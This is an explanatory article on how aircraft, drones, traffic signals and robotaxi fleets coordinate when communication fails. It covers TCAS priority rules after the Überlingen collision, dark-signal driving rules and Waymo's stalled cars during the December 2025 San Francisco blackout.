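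- **Approach.** If an approach to the airport begins at the clearance limit, the pilot starts it at the time the controller gave for expecting further clearance. Without such a time, the pilot uses the arrival time calculated from the flight plan. If no approach begins there, the pilot leaves the limit at the time the controller gave, or on arrival if there was none. The pilot then flies to a point where an approach does begin and starts down at the calculated arrival time.

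Suppose a plane takes off at 10:00 with a planned flying time of 90 minutes. The controller clears it through points A and B to point C at 5,000 feet, and tells the pilot to expect a later climb to 7,000 feet and further clearance at 11:20. The plane's radio fails at 10:06, while it is in cloud and the controller is steering it toward A.

1. The pilot flies straight to A, then to B and C as cleared.
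2. The plane climbs to 7,000 feet, the highest of the three altitudes. Hills between A and B raise the minimum there to 8,000 feet, so it flies that leg at 8,000 and then returns to 7,000.
3. It reaches C at 11:10 and circles until 11:20.
4. No approach begins at C, so the plane continues to D, where one does. It arrives at 11:26, waits until 11:30 and descends to land.

The plane with the broken radio circles for 14 minutes when it could have landed early. The delay makes sense because controllers expect it. According to *Two‐way Radio Communications Failure*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for pilots, controllers assume that a silent pilot is following section 91.185. They can therefore keep other aircraft away from the route and have the approach clear at 11:30. Unlike the two generals, the pilot and the controller agreed on the plan before they lost contact.

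Controllers can't perfectly predict what a pilot will do. The pilot decides whether the failure is an emergency, and in an emergency may deviate from the rule. A pilot who finds a gap in the clouds may land at an airport the controller didn't expect. The rule also has no timeout, so each pilot has to judge how long a silence means the radio has failed.

### Drones that lose their pilot

When a drone loses its link to the pilot on the ground, nobody on board can assess the situation, so its software follows a stored plan. The plan may be to circle while the drone tries to reconnect, return to its launch point or land at a chosen spot. This can make the drone more predictable than a human pilot, but only to someone who knows the plan. Because lost-link plans vary with the drone and the mission, unlike section 91.185, which is the same for every aircraft it covers, operators of larger drones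 in US controlled airspace give controllers the plan in advance. A drone with a transponder, the device that answers radar signals, can also transmit the code 7400 to signal a lost link. A piloted aircraft with a failed radio uses 7600.

A stored plan can go out of date during the flight. A straight route home at a preset height may be clear at takeoff but cross a busy approach path an hour later, so the operator has to keep updating the plan while the link still works. If several drones depend on one ground station, its failure could also send them all toward the same landing site, so they need different altitudes or arrival times to stay apart. A drone can't just stop and wait for a remote human, as a robotaxi can, because its battery or fuel will run out.

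### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Controllers sometimes fail to keep aircraft apart even when every radio works. Airliners therefore carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works independently of controllers and their equipment. The FAA explains the system's logic in a booklet on version 7.1.

1. **Detection.** Each unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance, direction and altitude. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left until the closest approach. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, it warns the crew of traffic at 48 seconds. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Both alerts also require the aircraft to be close in altitude or getting closer.
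2. **Choice of direction.** The unit projects the other aircraft's path and simulates both a climb and a descent for its own. It assumes that the pilot will react within 5 seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so. At these altitudes, enough means 600 feet.
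3. **Message.** Once a second, the unit sends the other aircraft a message that rules out one direction. A unit that has chosen to climb restricts the other to descending. If the second unit receives this before it has chosen, it takes the direction that is left.
4. **Tie-break.** Two units that choose at the same moment may pick the same direction. The one with the higher transponder address, a number that identifies the aircraft, then reverses its choice.

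The address gives two identical units different roles, much as a car's position on the right gives it priority at a crossing. If no message arrives, a unit chooses whether to climb or descend based only on the positions and movements of the two aircraft, as it would if the other had no TCAS. The two units will often still make opposite choices, since their relative positions favor a climb for the higher aircraft and a descent for the lower one.

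A time threshold alone would miss an aircraft that drifts closer very slowly, because the calculated time stays long even when the distance is short. TCAS therefore also uses a fixed distance, which is 1.1 nautical miles for a resolution advisory at cruising altitude.

The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS reduces near midair collisions to less than a tenth of the number expected without it, but would also cause a few new ones. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and its calculations can fail if the other aircraft reports a wrong altitude or maneuvers against that aircraft's own advisory.

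### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the events from flight recorders, TCAS data, radar and radio recordings, and interviews with the controller.

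Two controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace during the night shift, but one had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. The other was covering two workstations with separate radio frequencies and was busy with a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen. Technicians had put the radar system into a fallback mode for planned work. This removed the visual conflict alert, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, and the controller didn't know it was missing.

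The technicians had also switched off the direct phone lines to neighboring control centers, and the backup phone system had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on his own equipment more than two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through. He could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the BFU considers that he had good reason not to, because it would have broken the rules in force and probably confused everyone involved.

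The last 50 seconds went as follows, in Universal Time.

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins ordering a descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew start down as TCAS issues "climb" | TCAS issues "descend", and the crew respond about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledge it | |
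| 21:35:10 | | TCAS issues "increase descent", and the crew comply |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew report a TCAS descent by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collides with the Boeing at 34,890 feet | Collides with the Tupolev |

All 71 people died, 69 on the Tupolev and two on the Boeing.

TCAS issued its advisories on time. According to the recorded distances, the aircraft were then 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 729 knots. At that speed they would cover the distance in 35 seconds, which is the threshold for an advisory. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so it was the one that had to descend.

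In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot who had no duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was "guiding us down". At 21:35:02, the pilot flying pulled back on the controls and the descent stopped getting steeper. The controller repeated his order a second later, and the pilot soon pushed the nose down again. The controller also said the other aircraft was ahead to the right, but it was to the left.

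The controller did not know he was contradicting TCAS, because no automatic link sent him its advisories. The Boeing's crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, but part of the message overlapped with a call from the Airbus on his other frequency, and he missed it. The radar screen was also slow to show changes, since it refreshed only every 12 seconds.

Either instruction could have prevented the collision on its own. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, showed that the first TCAS advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. BFU concluded that the controller's late order would have avoided the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The recorded altitudes support this, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by impact and would have passed under the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level.

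### A rule that pointed both ways

The Tupolev crew's flight manual described visual observation and the correct execution of controllers' orders as the most important ways to avoid a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid. Another passage prohibited any maneuver contrary to a TCAS advisory, and the crew broke that rule by following the controller's order.

International rules were not much clearer. A technical annex from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, required pilots to avoid maneuvering against an advisory. But ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement", and did not cover an advisory that conflicted with a controller's order. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller had priority. But it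 also required pilots to respond to an advisory without delay.

Training may have added to the difference between the crews. The Boeing pilots had practiced TCAS responses in a simulator, and their company's manual told them never to maneuver against an advisory. The Tupolev crew's course was mainly theory, with practical training in an aircraft on the ground.

The BFU named the late order and the Tupolev's descent against its advisory as the immediate causes, and the contradictory regulations and the staffing in Zurich as systemic causes. That division seems fair. A better-trained crew might have chosen correctly, but regulators had for years left open the question of which instruction to follow, and the crew had only seconds to decide.

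### The warning from Japan

The same conflict had nearly killed far more people 17 months earlier. *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), from Eurocontrol's ACAS II Bulletin, describes how two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people converged on January 31, 2001. A DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet when a controller cleared a Boeing 747 to climb through its altitude. When the aircraft were about 10 miles apart, the controller noticed the mistake and ordered the 747 back down. At the same moment, TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

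The DC-10 crew followed TCAS, while the 747 crew followed the controller. The 747's captain could see the DC-10's vapor trail and believed the controller had accounted for all the traffic. Both aircraft descended as they approached each other, until their pilots swerved at the last moment. They passed an estimated 130 feet apart, although Fullbrook (2002), in *Flight International*, gives 10 meters (33 feet). The sudden maneuvers caused 100 injuries on the 747, nine of them serious.

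The Japanese investigation found that the 747 would have been at 37,800 feet at the closest point if it had followed its advisory. Seeing the DC-10 didn't help, because pilots can't reliably judge another aircraft's movement at that speed and altitude until it is very close. The investigators asked for international rules that gave collision avoidance systems priority over controllers. Fullbrook reported this after the collision over Überlingen.

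### Which instruction wins

ICAO's amended procedures require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The BFU had recommended that this apply whether the controller gave the instruction before, during or after the advisory. The timing matters because the Tupolev crew had already begun to obey the controller when TCAS issued its advisory to climb.

There is a reasonable case for trusting the controller instead, because a controller can plan for many aircraft at once and following an advisory may take a plane toward another aircraft's altitude. Early studies suggested that 90% of conflicts needed less than 300 feet of vertical movement. The FAA found that pilots in service often moved much further, which disrupted controllers' work and led to changes in version 7.0.

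But with 35 seconds left, TCAS has better information than the controller. It recalculates the time to closest approach every second, while Zurich's controller waited up to 12 seconds for a new radar picture. It has also coordinated complementary maneuvers with the other aircraft, which the controller may not know about. A pilot who obeys the controller instead may steer into the other aircraft's escape path. According to the BFU, TCAS only makes sense if crews everywhere follow it.

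TCAS takes priority over the controller only temporarily. Pilots may not maneuver on a traffic warning alone, and controllers must separate aircraft as if TCAS did not exist. When TCAS issues an advisory that requires leaving the cleared path, the pilot follows it and tells the controller as soon as possible. A controller who knows about the advisory must not contradict it. After TCAS announces "clear of conflict", the pilot returns to the clearance and the controller takes over again. Warnings about the ground or wind shear (a sudden change in wind) take priority over TCAS.

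The FAA and Eurocontrol still disagree on whether pilots may disregard an advisory when they can see the other aircraft. The FAA's guidance allows it if the crew have definitely seen the aircraft and can ensure separation. Eurocontrol's bulletin tells pilots to follow the advisory even if they believe they can see the traffic. The near miss over Japan supports Eurocontrol's stricter rule, since the 747 crew had the DC-10 in sight throughout. Both agencies agree that a pilot should never maneuver in the opposite direction to an advisory.

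### When the other crew disobeys

A priority rule doesn't protect a crew from a peer that ignores it. TCAS can reverse its advisories, for instance by telling the climbing aircraft to descend and the descending one to climb. The version on the 747 and the DC-10 couldn't do this in their situation. The aircraft over Überlingen had version 7.0, which could reverse advisories between two TCAS aircraft, but only under several conditions:

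- At least 9 seconds had passed since the first advisory, and at least 4 remained before the calculated collision.
- The new direction would give more separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

The limits keep TCAS from reversing its instructions so often that pilots stop trusting it. But the Boeing and the Tupolev descended at similar rates and stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude, so they never met the conditions for a reversal. TCAS kept instructing the Tupolev to climb while its crew continued to descend, and it instructed the Boeing to descend faster.

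Engineers had developed a change to the TCAS logic before the accident. Eurocontrol's simulation showed that the change would have reversed the advisories and separated the aircraft, provided the Boeing crew followed its new advisory. TCAS version 7.1, whose standards were approved in June 2008, can reverse the advisories when two aircraft chase each other up or down while one crew ignores its coordinated advisory.

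*Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (2009), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describes a second problem that Version 7.1 addressed. Pilots sometimes responded to "adjust vertical speed, adjust" by climbing or descending faster, when the correct response was always to do so more slowly. Version 7.1 replaced that instruction with "level off, level off". ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*, due to apply from November 2022, added a newer family of systems, ACAS X, to the international standards. ACAS X includes a version for large airliners and modes that prevent unwanted alerts, for example when aircraft land on parallel runways.

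### Newark's controllers go silent

On April 28, 2025, controllers in Philadelphia who guide flights into and out of Newark, New Jersey, lost both radar and radio for about 90 seconds because of a telecommunications failure. It happened again on May 9 for about as long, and no aircraft collided either time.

The Newark outage was harder to manage than the case section 91.185 handles best, in which a single aircraft goes silent and controllers can move everyone else out of its way. At Newark, a common-cause failure cut off the coordinator from all its aircraft at once, and for 90 seconds those controllers couldn't clear space for anyone. A plane flying at 250 knots covers more than six nautical miles in that time. For comparison, Zurich's controllers normally kept aircraft at the same altitude at least five miles apart.

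The pilots still had their last clearances, and the rule tells a pilot who was following compass headings where to go next. But a pilot has to notice the failure before applying the rule, and a minute without a call may seem normal. A crew waiting for an instruction to turn could fly some way past the turning point before becoming suspicious.

TCAS remained available because it doesn't depend on ground equipment. But it stops issuing resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, so it offers less protection just before landing, when crews have to rely on the airport's tower and their own eyes. Two short outages without a collision are weak evidence that a longer one would be safe, because more aircraft would reach the end of their clearances and have to start their approaches without help. The FAA later limited the number of flights at Newark, which gave controllers more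 room for error.

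## Dark traffic signals shared by people and robot vehicles

A traffic signal is also a coordinator, and engineers have planned how it should fail. Its lights flash if the equipment develops a dangerous fault and go dark if the power goes out. In both cases, drivers have to work out among themselves the order in which they cross, which they can do without exchanging messages. Automated cars at the same intersection have to fit into that order or improve on it.

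### How a signal fails on purpose

The worst thing a signal's controller can do is show green to two streams of traffic whose paths cross. MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023) explains that a separate device, called a conflict monitor or malfunction management unit, protects against this. If it detects an unsafe condition, it overrides the controller and makes all the lights flash. Lopez (2024), in *Geeking out on traffic signals*, calls the controller the manager of the signals and the monitor the watchdog.

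California's rules, in Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), also require a flasher that keeps the lights flashing even if someone switches off or removes the controller, the monitor or both. The fallback therefore doesn't depend on the parts most likely to have failed.

The signal can fall back much faster than it can recover. The monitor may start the flashing at any moment, even during a green, whereas a scheduled change must wait for a suitable point in the cycle. Normal operation must resume with a green for the main street. If all the lights were flashing red, they first turn steady red, preferably for at least six seconds. According to Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base*, the signal keeps flashing after a fault until a technician fixes the problem.

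Jefferson County also mentions that strong winds or a crash can rotate a signal head so that its lights face the wrong street. A monitor of this kind would probably miss the fault because the equipment is still showing the right colors, but a driver could see a green meant for another street. This is a gray failure, since the signal looks healthy to one observer and dangerous to another.

Engineers disagree about which colors signals should flash. A flashing red means stop, then go when it is safe, while a flashing yellow means go with caution. Caltrans recommends yellow for the main street and red for the others, except where every approach gets red. The Texas transportation department's *Flashing Operation* recommends only red after a malfunction and warns that mixed colors can violate drivers' expectations.

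Observations from Atlanta support the Texas rule. *Mode of flashing for malfunctioning traffic signals*, by Hunter, Jenior and colleagues, covers 34 malfunctions with mixed flashing (yellow for the main street, red for the side street) and nine with all-red flashing, and documents a lot of confusion. At some of the mixed intersections, more than 75% of drivers going straight on the main street stopped at the flashing yellow, although they didn't have to. A driver on the side street might then assume that the main street also has red and pull out in front of a car that doesn't stop. All-red flashing is slower for the main street, but drivers don't have to guess what color the others see.

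### Why a dark signal needs no messages

The California DMV tells drivers to treat a signal that isn't working as an all-way stop. The statute, reproduced by the American Public Works Association, requires them to stop and then proceed with caution when it is safe. If two vehicles arrive at the same time, the one on the right goes first, as at other intersections, except that a driver whose road ends at the intersection yields to traffic on the road that continues.

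Drivers can follow the rule without communicating because they can see everything it depends on, namely that the light is out, who has already stopped and who is on the right. Everyone at the crossing also learns of the failure at the same time. If only half the drivers knew that the signal had failed, the other half would keep driving as if they had a green light.

An unlit traffic signal is easy to miss at night because drivers have to notice the absence of a light, whereas a flashing signal draws their attention. A power outage in Austin, Texas, left 118 signals completely dark at its peak. Austin Monitor's *Dark traffic signals lead to havoc hazards across Austin* (2023) describes close calls and collisions as cars drove straight through intersections, particularly at night.

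Crashes at dark signals may be unusually severe. According to a research proposal from UTRC, a university transportation research center in New York, 80 to 90% of dark-signal crashes in 2003 and 2004 caused injuries, compared with 33% of all crashes in the state. The figures don't show how often such crashes happen, and minor ones may be more likely to go unreported during a blackout.

Backup batteries can keep traffic signals working temporarily when the power fails. About half of Austin's more than 1,000 signals have a battery that lasts up to six hours. TxDOT's *Uninterruptible Power Supply/Battery Back-up (UPS/BBU) System* recommends them on roads carrying more than 20,000 vehicles a day and where drivers would find it hardest to take turns, such as intersections with wide medians or complicated left turns.

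### How much traffic the rule can handle

An all-way stop handles less traffic than a signal at a busy crossing because every car has to stop and start again, and few can go at once. *Capacity at All-Way Stop Control Intersections* (Al-Kaisy and Doruk, 2023) reports a measured capacity of 400 to 1,400 vehicles an hour at one intersection in Bozeman, Montana, with a single lane from each direction and many pedestrians.

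*Stops vs. Signals* (streets.mn, 2013) compares rough traffic counts at one five-way intersection. About 1,600 road users an hour got through while it was an all-way stop during construction, 18% fewer than the 1,948 reported with a signal. But the signal figure came from counting 147 vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in 4 minutes 18 seconds, which works out to about 2,050 an hour and a loss of 22%. A loss of about a fifth is therefore a reasonable estimate for that intersection, but a few minutes of counting can't establish a general figure. Large intersections probably lose more, since a signal can release several lanes together.

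### Reservations with room for human drivers

In Dresner and Stone's reservation system, the signal can work perfectly and still be unable to coordinate everyone, because people can't request a slot by radio. FCFS-Light, the version of the system that the crash experiment with 5% human drivers used, adds ordinary traffic lights for them. Automated cars may cross on red if they have a reservation. When a car requests one, the manager does the following:

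1. It works out what color the light for that lane will be when the car arrives.
2. If the light will be green, it grants the request. If it will be yellow, it refuses.
3. If the light will be red, it simulates the car's path. It grants the request only if no other car has reserved the tiles and they don't belong to a path from a lane with a green or yellow light.

The manager has no data on where the human drivers are, so it treats every place one could be as occupied. If the northbound left-turn lane has a green light, every tile that a car could use to make that turn is off limits, even if the lane is empty. This protects people without detecting them, but it wastes space.

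The amount of wasted space depends on the pattern of the lights. Dresner and Stone tested two patterns. The first gives green to all the lanes from one direction, then to the next direction. This is roughly what human drivers are used to, but an automated car facing red can only turn right. The second gives green to one lane at a time, which leaves most of the crossing free for reservations. With three lanes from each direction, though, a human driver may have to wait while eleven other lanes take their turns.

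The one-lane pattern therefore makes sense only when few drivers are human, and Dresner and Stone used it when their share was below 10%. At 5%, it greatly reduced the average delay, but in light traffic human drivers waited longer than they would have at an ordinary signal.

A larger share of human drivers also reduces the benefit because more automated cars get stuck behind people waiting at red lights and can't use their reservations. If the two kinds of car are mixed at random, the chance that the first five cars in a lane are all automated is 77% with 5% human drivers, 59% with 10% and 3% with 50%.

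The sources disagree about what share of human drivers erases the reservation system's advantage over traffic signals. Dresner and Stone still found somewhat lower average delays than with a normal signal when half the drivers were human. Sarker (2023), in *Analyzing Behaviors of Mixed Traffic via Reinforcement Learning at Unsignalized Intersections*, reports that the system did no better than signals when more than 10% were human. In both accounts, most of the gain comes when almost every car is automated. A later version, H-AIM, detects approaching human drivers, so it can release the space for a lane when none are coming.

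FCFS-Light also doesn't fully handle a blackout, because it communicates with people only through the lights. If the lights go dark, people start taking turns, but automated cars still may not enter without a reservation. If the manager has lost power too, the cars will wait at the line indefinitely unless someone has programmed them with the all-way-stop rule.

### Robot vehicles as moving traffic lights

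In *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) removed both the traffic lights and the manager. They use "robot vehicle" to mean an automated car running their software. When a robot vehicle stops at the line, it holds back everyone behind it, so it can regulate human drivers who receive no messages.

The vehicles learned when to stop by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in simulation and gradually favors those that earn more reward. The simulated traffic matched vehicle counts from real intersections in Colorado Springs. From 30 m before the crossing, each robot vehicle observes:

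- its own distance from the crossing;
- the queue length and average waiting time for each of eight movements, which are going straight and turning left from each of the four directions;
- whether a car occupies each of ten segments along each of those eight paths inside the crossing.

That makes 97 numbers. The vehicle's own sensors supply the occupied segments, and other robot vehicles report queues and waiting times by radio. They estimate each queue from their distance to the crossing, so one stopped 20 m away reports four cars, at 5 m each. The estimate leaves out human-driven cars behind the last robot vehicle, so it is too low when there are few robots.

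Once a second, the vehicle chooses to stop or go. If it goes, it earns a reward equal to the average waiting time in its direction divided by 200 seconds. If it stops, it loses the same amount. It also loses 1 if its movement conflicts with another vehicle in the crossing.

Suppose cars in the vehicle's direction have waited 40 seconds on average. The reward for going is 0.2 if the way is clear and −0.8 if there is a conflict, while the reward for stopping is −0.2. The vehicle should therefore go only if the way is clear. Once the average wait exceeds 100 seconds, however, going has a higher immediate reward than stopping, even if there is a conflict. At 120 seconds, for example, the reward is −0.4 for going into a conflict and −0.6 for stopping.

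The reward alone can't keep the crossing safe, so a fixed rule checks every decision. A robot vehicle may not enter while a vehicle on a conflicting path is inside. If several robot vehicles on conflicting paths try to enter at once, the one with the highest combined score for waiting time and queue length goes first. This lets vehicles running identical software break ties. Without the rule, traffic jammed during training and none of the learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried made progress.

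### The simulated blackout

In the blackout test, the lights at one intersection failed after 5 minutes. With only human drivers, gridlock formed within 15 minutes. When half the vehicles were robots, there was no congestion. Waiting times also stayed low and stable in similar tests at all four training intersections.

Preventing gridlock took far fewer robots than matching a working signal. At one intersection with about 700 vehicles an hour, 5% robots was enough to keep the average speed above 1 m/s, Wang and colleagues' threshold for congestion. The table compares average waiting times at the four intersections with those under the city's working signals.

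| Intersection | 50% robots | 60% robots | 70% robots | 100% robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 15% longer | About the same | 26% shorter | 42% shorter |
| II | 42% shorter | 49% shorter | 49% shorter | 53% shorter |
| III | 41% longer | 3% longer | 3% shorter | 22% shorter |
| IV | 16% longer | 8% shorter | 10% shorter | 67% shorter |

Wang and colleagues say their method starts to beat traffic signals when 60% of vehicles are robots, but it beat them at all four intersections only from 70%. For scale, the median wait with the signal at intersection I was 46.5 seconds. At a fifth intersection, with 70% robots, the average wait was 19.9 seconds.

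The robots also coped with bad radio links. In the hardest test, each message had to pass through three links, each with a 20% chance of losing it, so only about half arrived. Waiting times rose but remained acceptable. It was more serious when some of the robots suddenly reverted to human driving. Waiting times stayed low at one intersection, but at the other three they held steady only in the runs at the 90% level.

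The weakest part of the experiment is its simulated human drivers, who follow a formula for keeping their distance from the car ahead. Without lights or robots, they became congested at only 200 vehicles an hour. Real drivers at the stop signs in Bozeman managed at least twice that with one lane from each direction, while the simulated intersection had 19 lanes in use. The finding that 5% robots can prevent gridlock may therefore depend more on how the simulated people drive than on what the robots do. The simulator also prevents collisions automatically, so the results can't show whether the method is safe.

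### What drivers in Memphis did

Sarker, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Beacon*, used video of two large intersections in Memphis, Tennessee, that lost power on July 19, 2023, to record when each vehicle arrived and which lanes it used. Between 1,983 and 2,453 vehicles an hour got through, about ten to twelve times the volume at which Wang and colleagues' simulated drivers became gridlocked. The intersections differ, but a gap that large suggests that people are much better at sharing a dark intersection than the simulated drivers were.

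The data don't include speeds or positions, so they can't show which drivers stopped or yielded, or how many nearly crashed. There is also no matching count with the signals on, so the loss of capacity is unknown.

Sarker and colleagues fed the recorded traffic into a simulator and concluded that people organizing themselves can outperform signals with fixed timing. Average waiting times were 2 to 20 seconds in the simulated blackout and 17 to 48 seconds with the signals. This is hard to accept as a finding about real drivers, because the simulated ones seem to have ignored the law. In later runs, the average wait at one intersection was 0.16 seconds, which is impossible if most cars stopped completely.

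Those later runs also tested robot vehicles, using a method based on Wang and colleagues'. The table gives average waiting times in seconds.

| Intersection and traffic | No robots | 20% robots | 60% robots | 100% robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodlett, noon | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Goodlett, afternoon | 0.78 | 3.20 | 2.86 | 2.59 |
| Goodlett, afternoon plus 25% | 6.48 | 7.81 | 2.33 | 3.06 |
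| Goodlett, afternoon plus 50% | 63.19 | 49.18 | 36.60 | 52.31 |
| Mendenhall, noon | 3.60 | 3.72 | 2.56 | 1.88 |
| Mendenhall, afternoon | 16.21 | 2.11 | 1.98 | 1.06 |

Robot vehicles helped most where human drivers were already getting in each other's way, but they made waits slightly longer where traffic flowed freely. So a robot vehicle at a dark signal may do best to take turns with other drivers and start regulating traffic only when queues build up.

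### Machines that always yield

Taking turns works only if other drivers let the robot take its turn. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, raised this problem in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), using a game-theory model of a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk. A pedestrian normally hesitates because the driver may be distracted or unwilling to stop. An automated car that avoids every risk removes that doubt, so people can step out whenever they like. Millard-Ball expected this to make cities better for walking, but also to slow automated cars so much that fewer people would want one.

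The crossing game leads to the same conclusion for drivers, since going is the better choice only if the other car is more than about 99% likely to yield. People can rarely be that sure of a human driver. But if they can recognize an automated car that always yields, their best choice is always to go, and the automated car gains nothing. At a dark signal with steady traffic, it might never cross.

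By the same arithmetic, if a car insisted on its turn slightly more than 1% of the time, people would do better not to exploit it. But nobody should program a car to accept a collision as a deterrent. A real car can creep forward to claim its turn and still brake if necessary, though people who learn that it will always brake can ignore the creeping too. Millard-Ball's problem is therefore hard to solve with driving style alone. Enforcing traffic rules would help, because drivers who cut in would risk a fine even when there is no risk of a crash.

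The evidence from failed signals is mixed, and it is indirect because it mostly concerns people dealing with other people. Some drivers in Austin went through dark signals without stopping, even though they had no guarantee that anyone would yield. In Atlanta, many drivers yielded when they had the right of way. Confusion and habit seem to matter at least as much as calculated advantage.

Wang and colleagues' experiments can't settle the question because their simulated drivers never learn how robots behave. The researchers do warn that when robots are scarce, human drivers can get around them by changing lanes, which can lead to congestion and deadlock. During the San Francisco blackout, robotaxis had to share dark signals with real drivers, and the more immediate problem was that many of the robotaxis stopped.

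## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan

Traffic signals and remote staff coordinate robotaxis, which are taxis that drive themselves. The signals show when a car may cross, and the staff advise it when its software is uncertain. In San Francisco in December 2025, a power cut took out the signals, and so many cars then requested help that the staff responded late. In Wuhan, China, at least 100 cars stopped in traffic on one evening in March 2026. Five months later, their operator, Baidu, had still not explained why. In both cities, the cars' fallback was to stop and wait. This protects people when one car's software is uncertain, but it can block traffic across a city when a whole fleet does it at once.

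### Where a car may stop

SAE J3016, the engineering standard for levels of driving automation, defines the minimal risk condition as a stable stop for a trip that can't or shouldn't continue. Either a person or the automated system may make the stop. The vehicle may stop in its current lane, move out of traffic first, or return to a depot, so even a car stopped in the middle lane of an expressway can meet the definition.

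In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith repeats an argument he has made for four years, that the concept of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard every such stop must meet. He also questions how to classify a car that pauses for remote advice. A level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith considers a car properly level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not, it is arguably level 3.

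The definition also doesn't cover a car waiting for advice, because the car hasn't given up its trip. Its designers expect the pause to last seconds, so they have little reason to make it look for a good place to stop. If the answer takes ten minutes, the car has in effect made its final stop wherever it happened to pause.

### More than 7,000 dark signals

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, as Fortune reported. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had hundreds of robotaxis in the city. The company's own account, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and its testimony at a city hearing in March 2026, which the news site The Voice of San Francisco covered, give this sequence:

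1. Early in the outage, the cars treated dark signals as all-way stops and mostly kept going.
2. Some cars asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.
3. Into the evening, the requests came faster than the staff could answer them. Cars stood at intersections while they waited, which added to traffic jams that the dark signals had already caused.
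4. The utility's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo paused its service, told cars to pull over and park, and began returning them to depots in waves.
5. Service resumed the next afternoon, except in areas that still had no power.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. They also made 1,593 long stops in the affected area during the peak of the outage. The state regulator counts a stop as long if the car stands for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help.

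Several accounts report those stops as individual cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, as does the hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. But a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m., so 1,593 must be the number of stops, about two per car on average. The stops add up to at least 53 hours of standing in the road. The true total is probably much higher, but Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

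In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve or move the rest. KQED reports 62 retrievals by Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks, plus two cars moved by first responders. SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals and at least two removals by first responders. Either count is about 4% of the stops.

Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, more than three quarters of the 7,000 crossings were made without a long stop, so the rule for dark signals seems to have worked. The weak point was the extra confirmation, which Waymo had added to make the crossings safer.

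### How a backlog forms

When the supervisors questioned Waymo in March, it had about 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. That is enough if few cars need help at once. The wait for help stays close to zero until requests exceed what the staff can handle, then grows for as long as the excess lasts.

Waymo hasn't published how long a request takes or how many assistants were available for San Francisco that evening, so the following numbers are illustrative. If 20 assistants are available and each request takes two minutes, they can answer 10 requests a minute.

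The standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 8 seconds at 8 requests a minute, assuming that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. At 12 a minute, 2 more requests arrive each minute than the staff can answer, so the line keeps growing.

| Time since requests rose to 12 a minute | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 | 2 minutes |
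| 30 minutes | 60 | 6 minutes |
| 1 hour | 120 | 12 minutes |
| 2 hours | 240 | 24 minutes |

If requests rise by 50%, the wait grows from seconds to 12 minutes within an hour. If requests then drop back to 8 a minute, the staff reduce the backlog by only 2 requests a minute and need another hour to clear it.

Delay can also create more requests. By the time an assistant replies, the traffic may have changed, and the car may have to send another request. If one answer in four leads to a repeat, each problem takes 1.33 requests on average. The manageable load of 8 requests a minute then rises to 10.7, more than the staff can handle, even though no additional cars have had problems.

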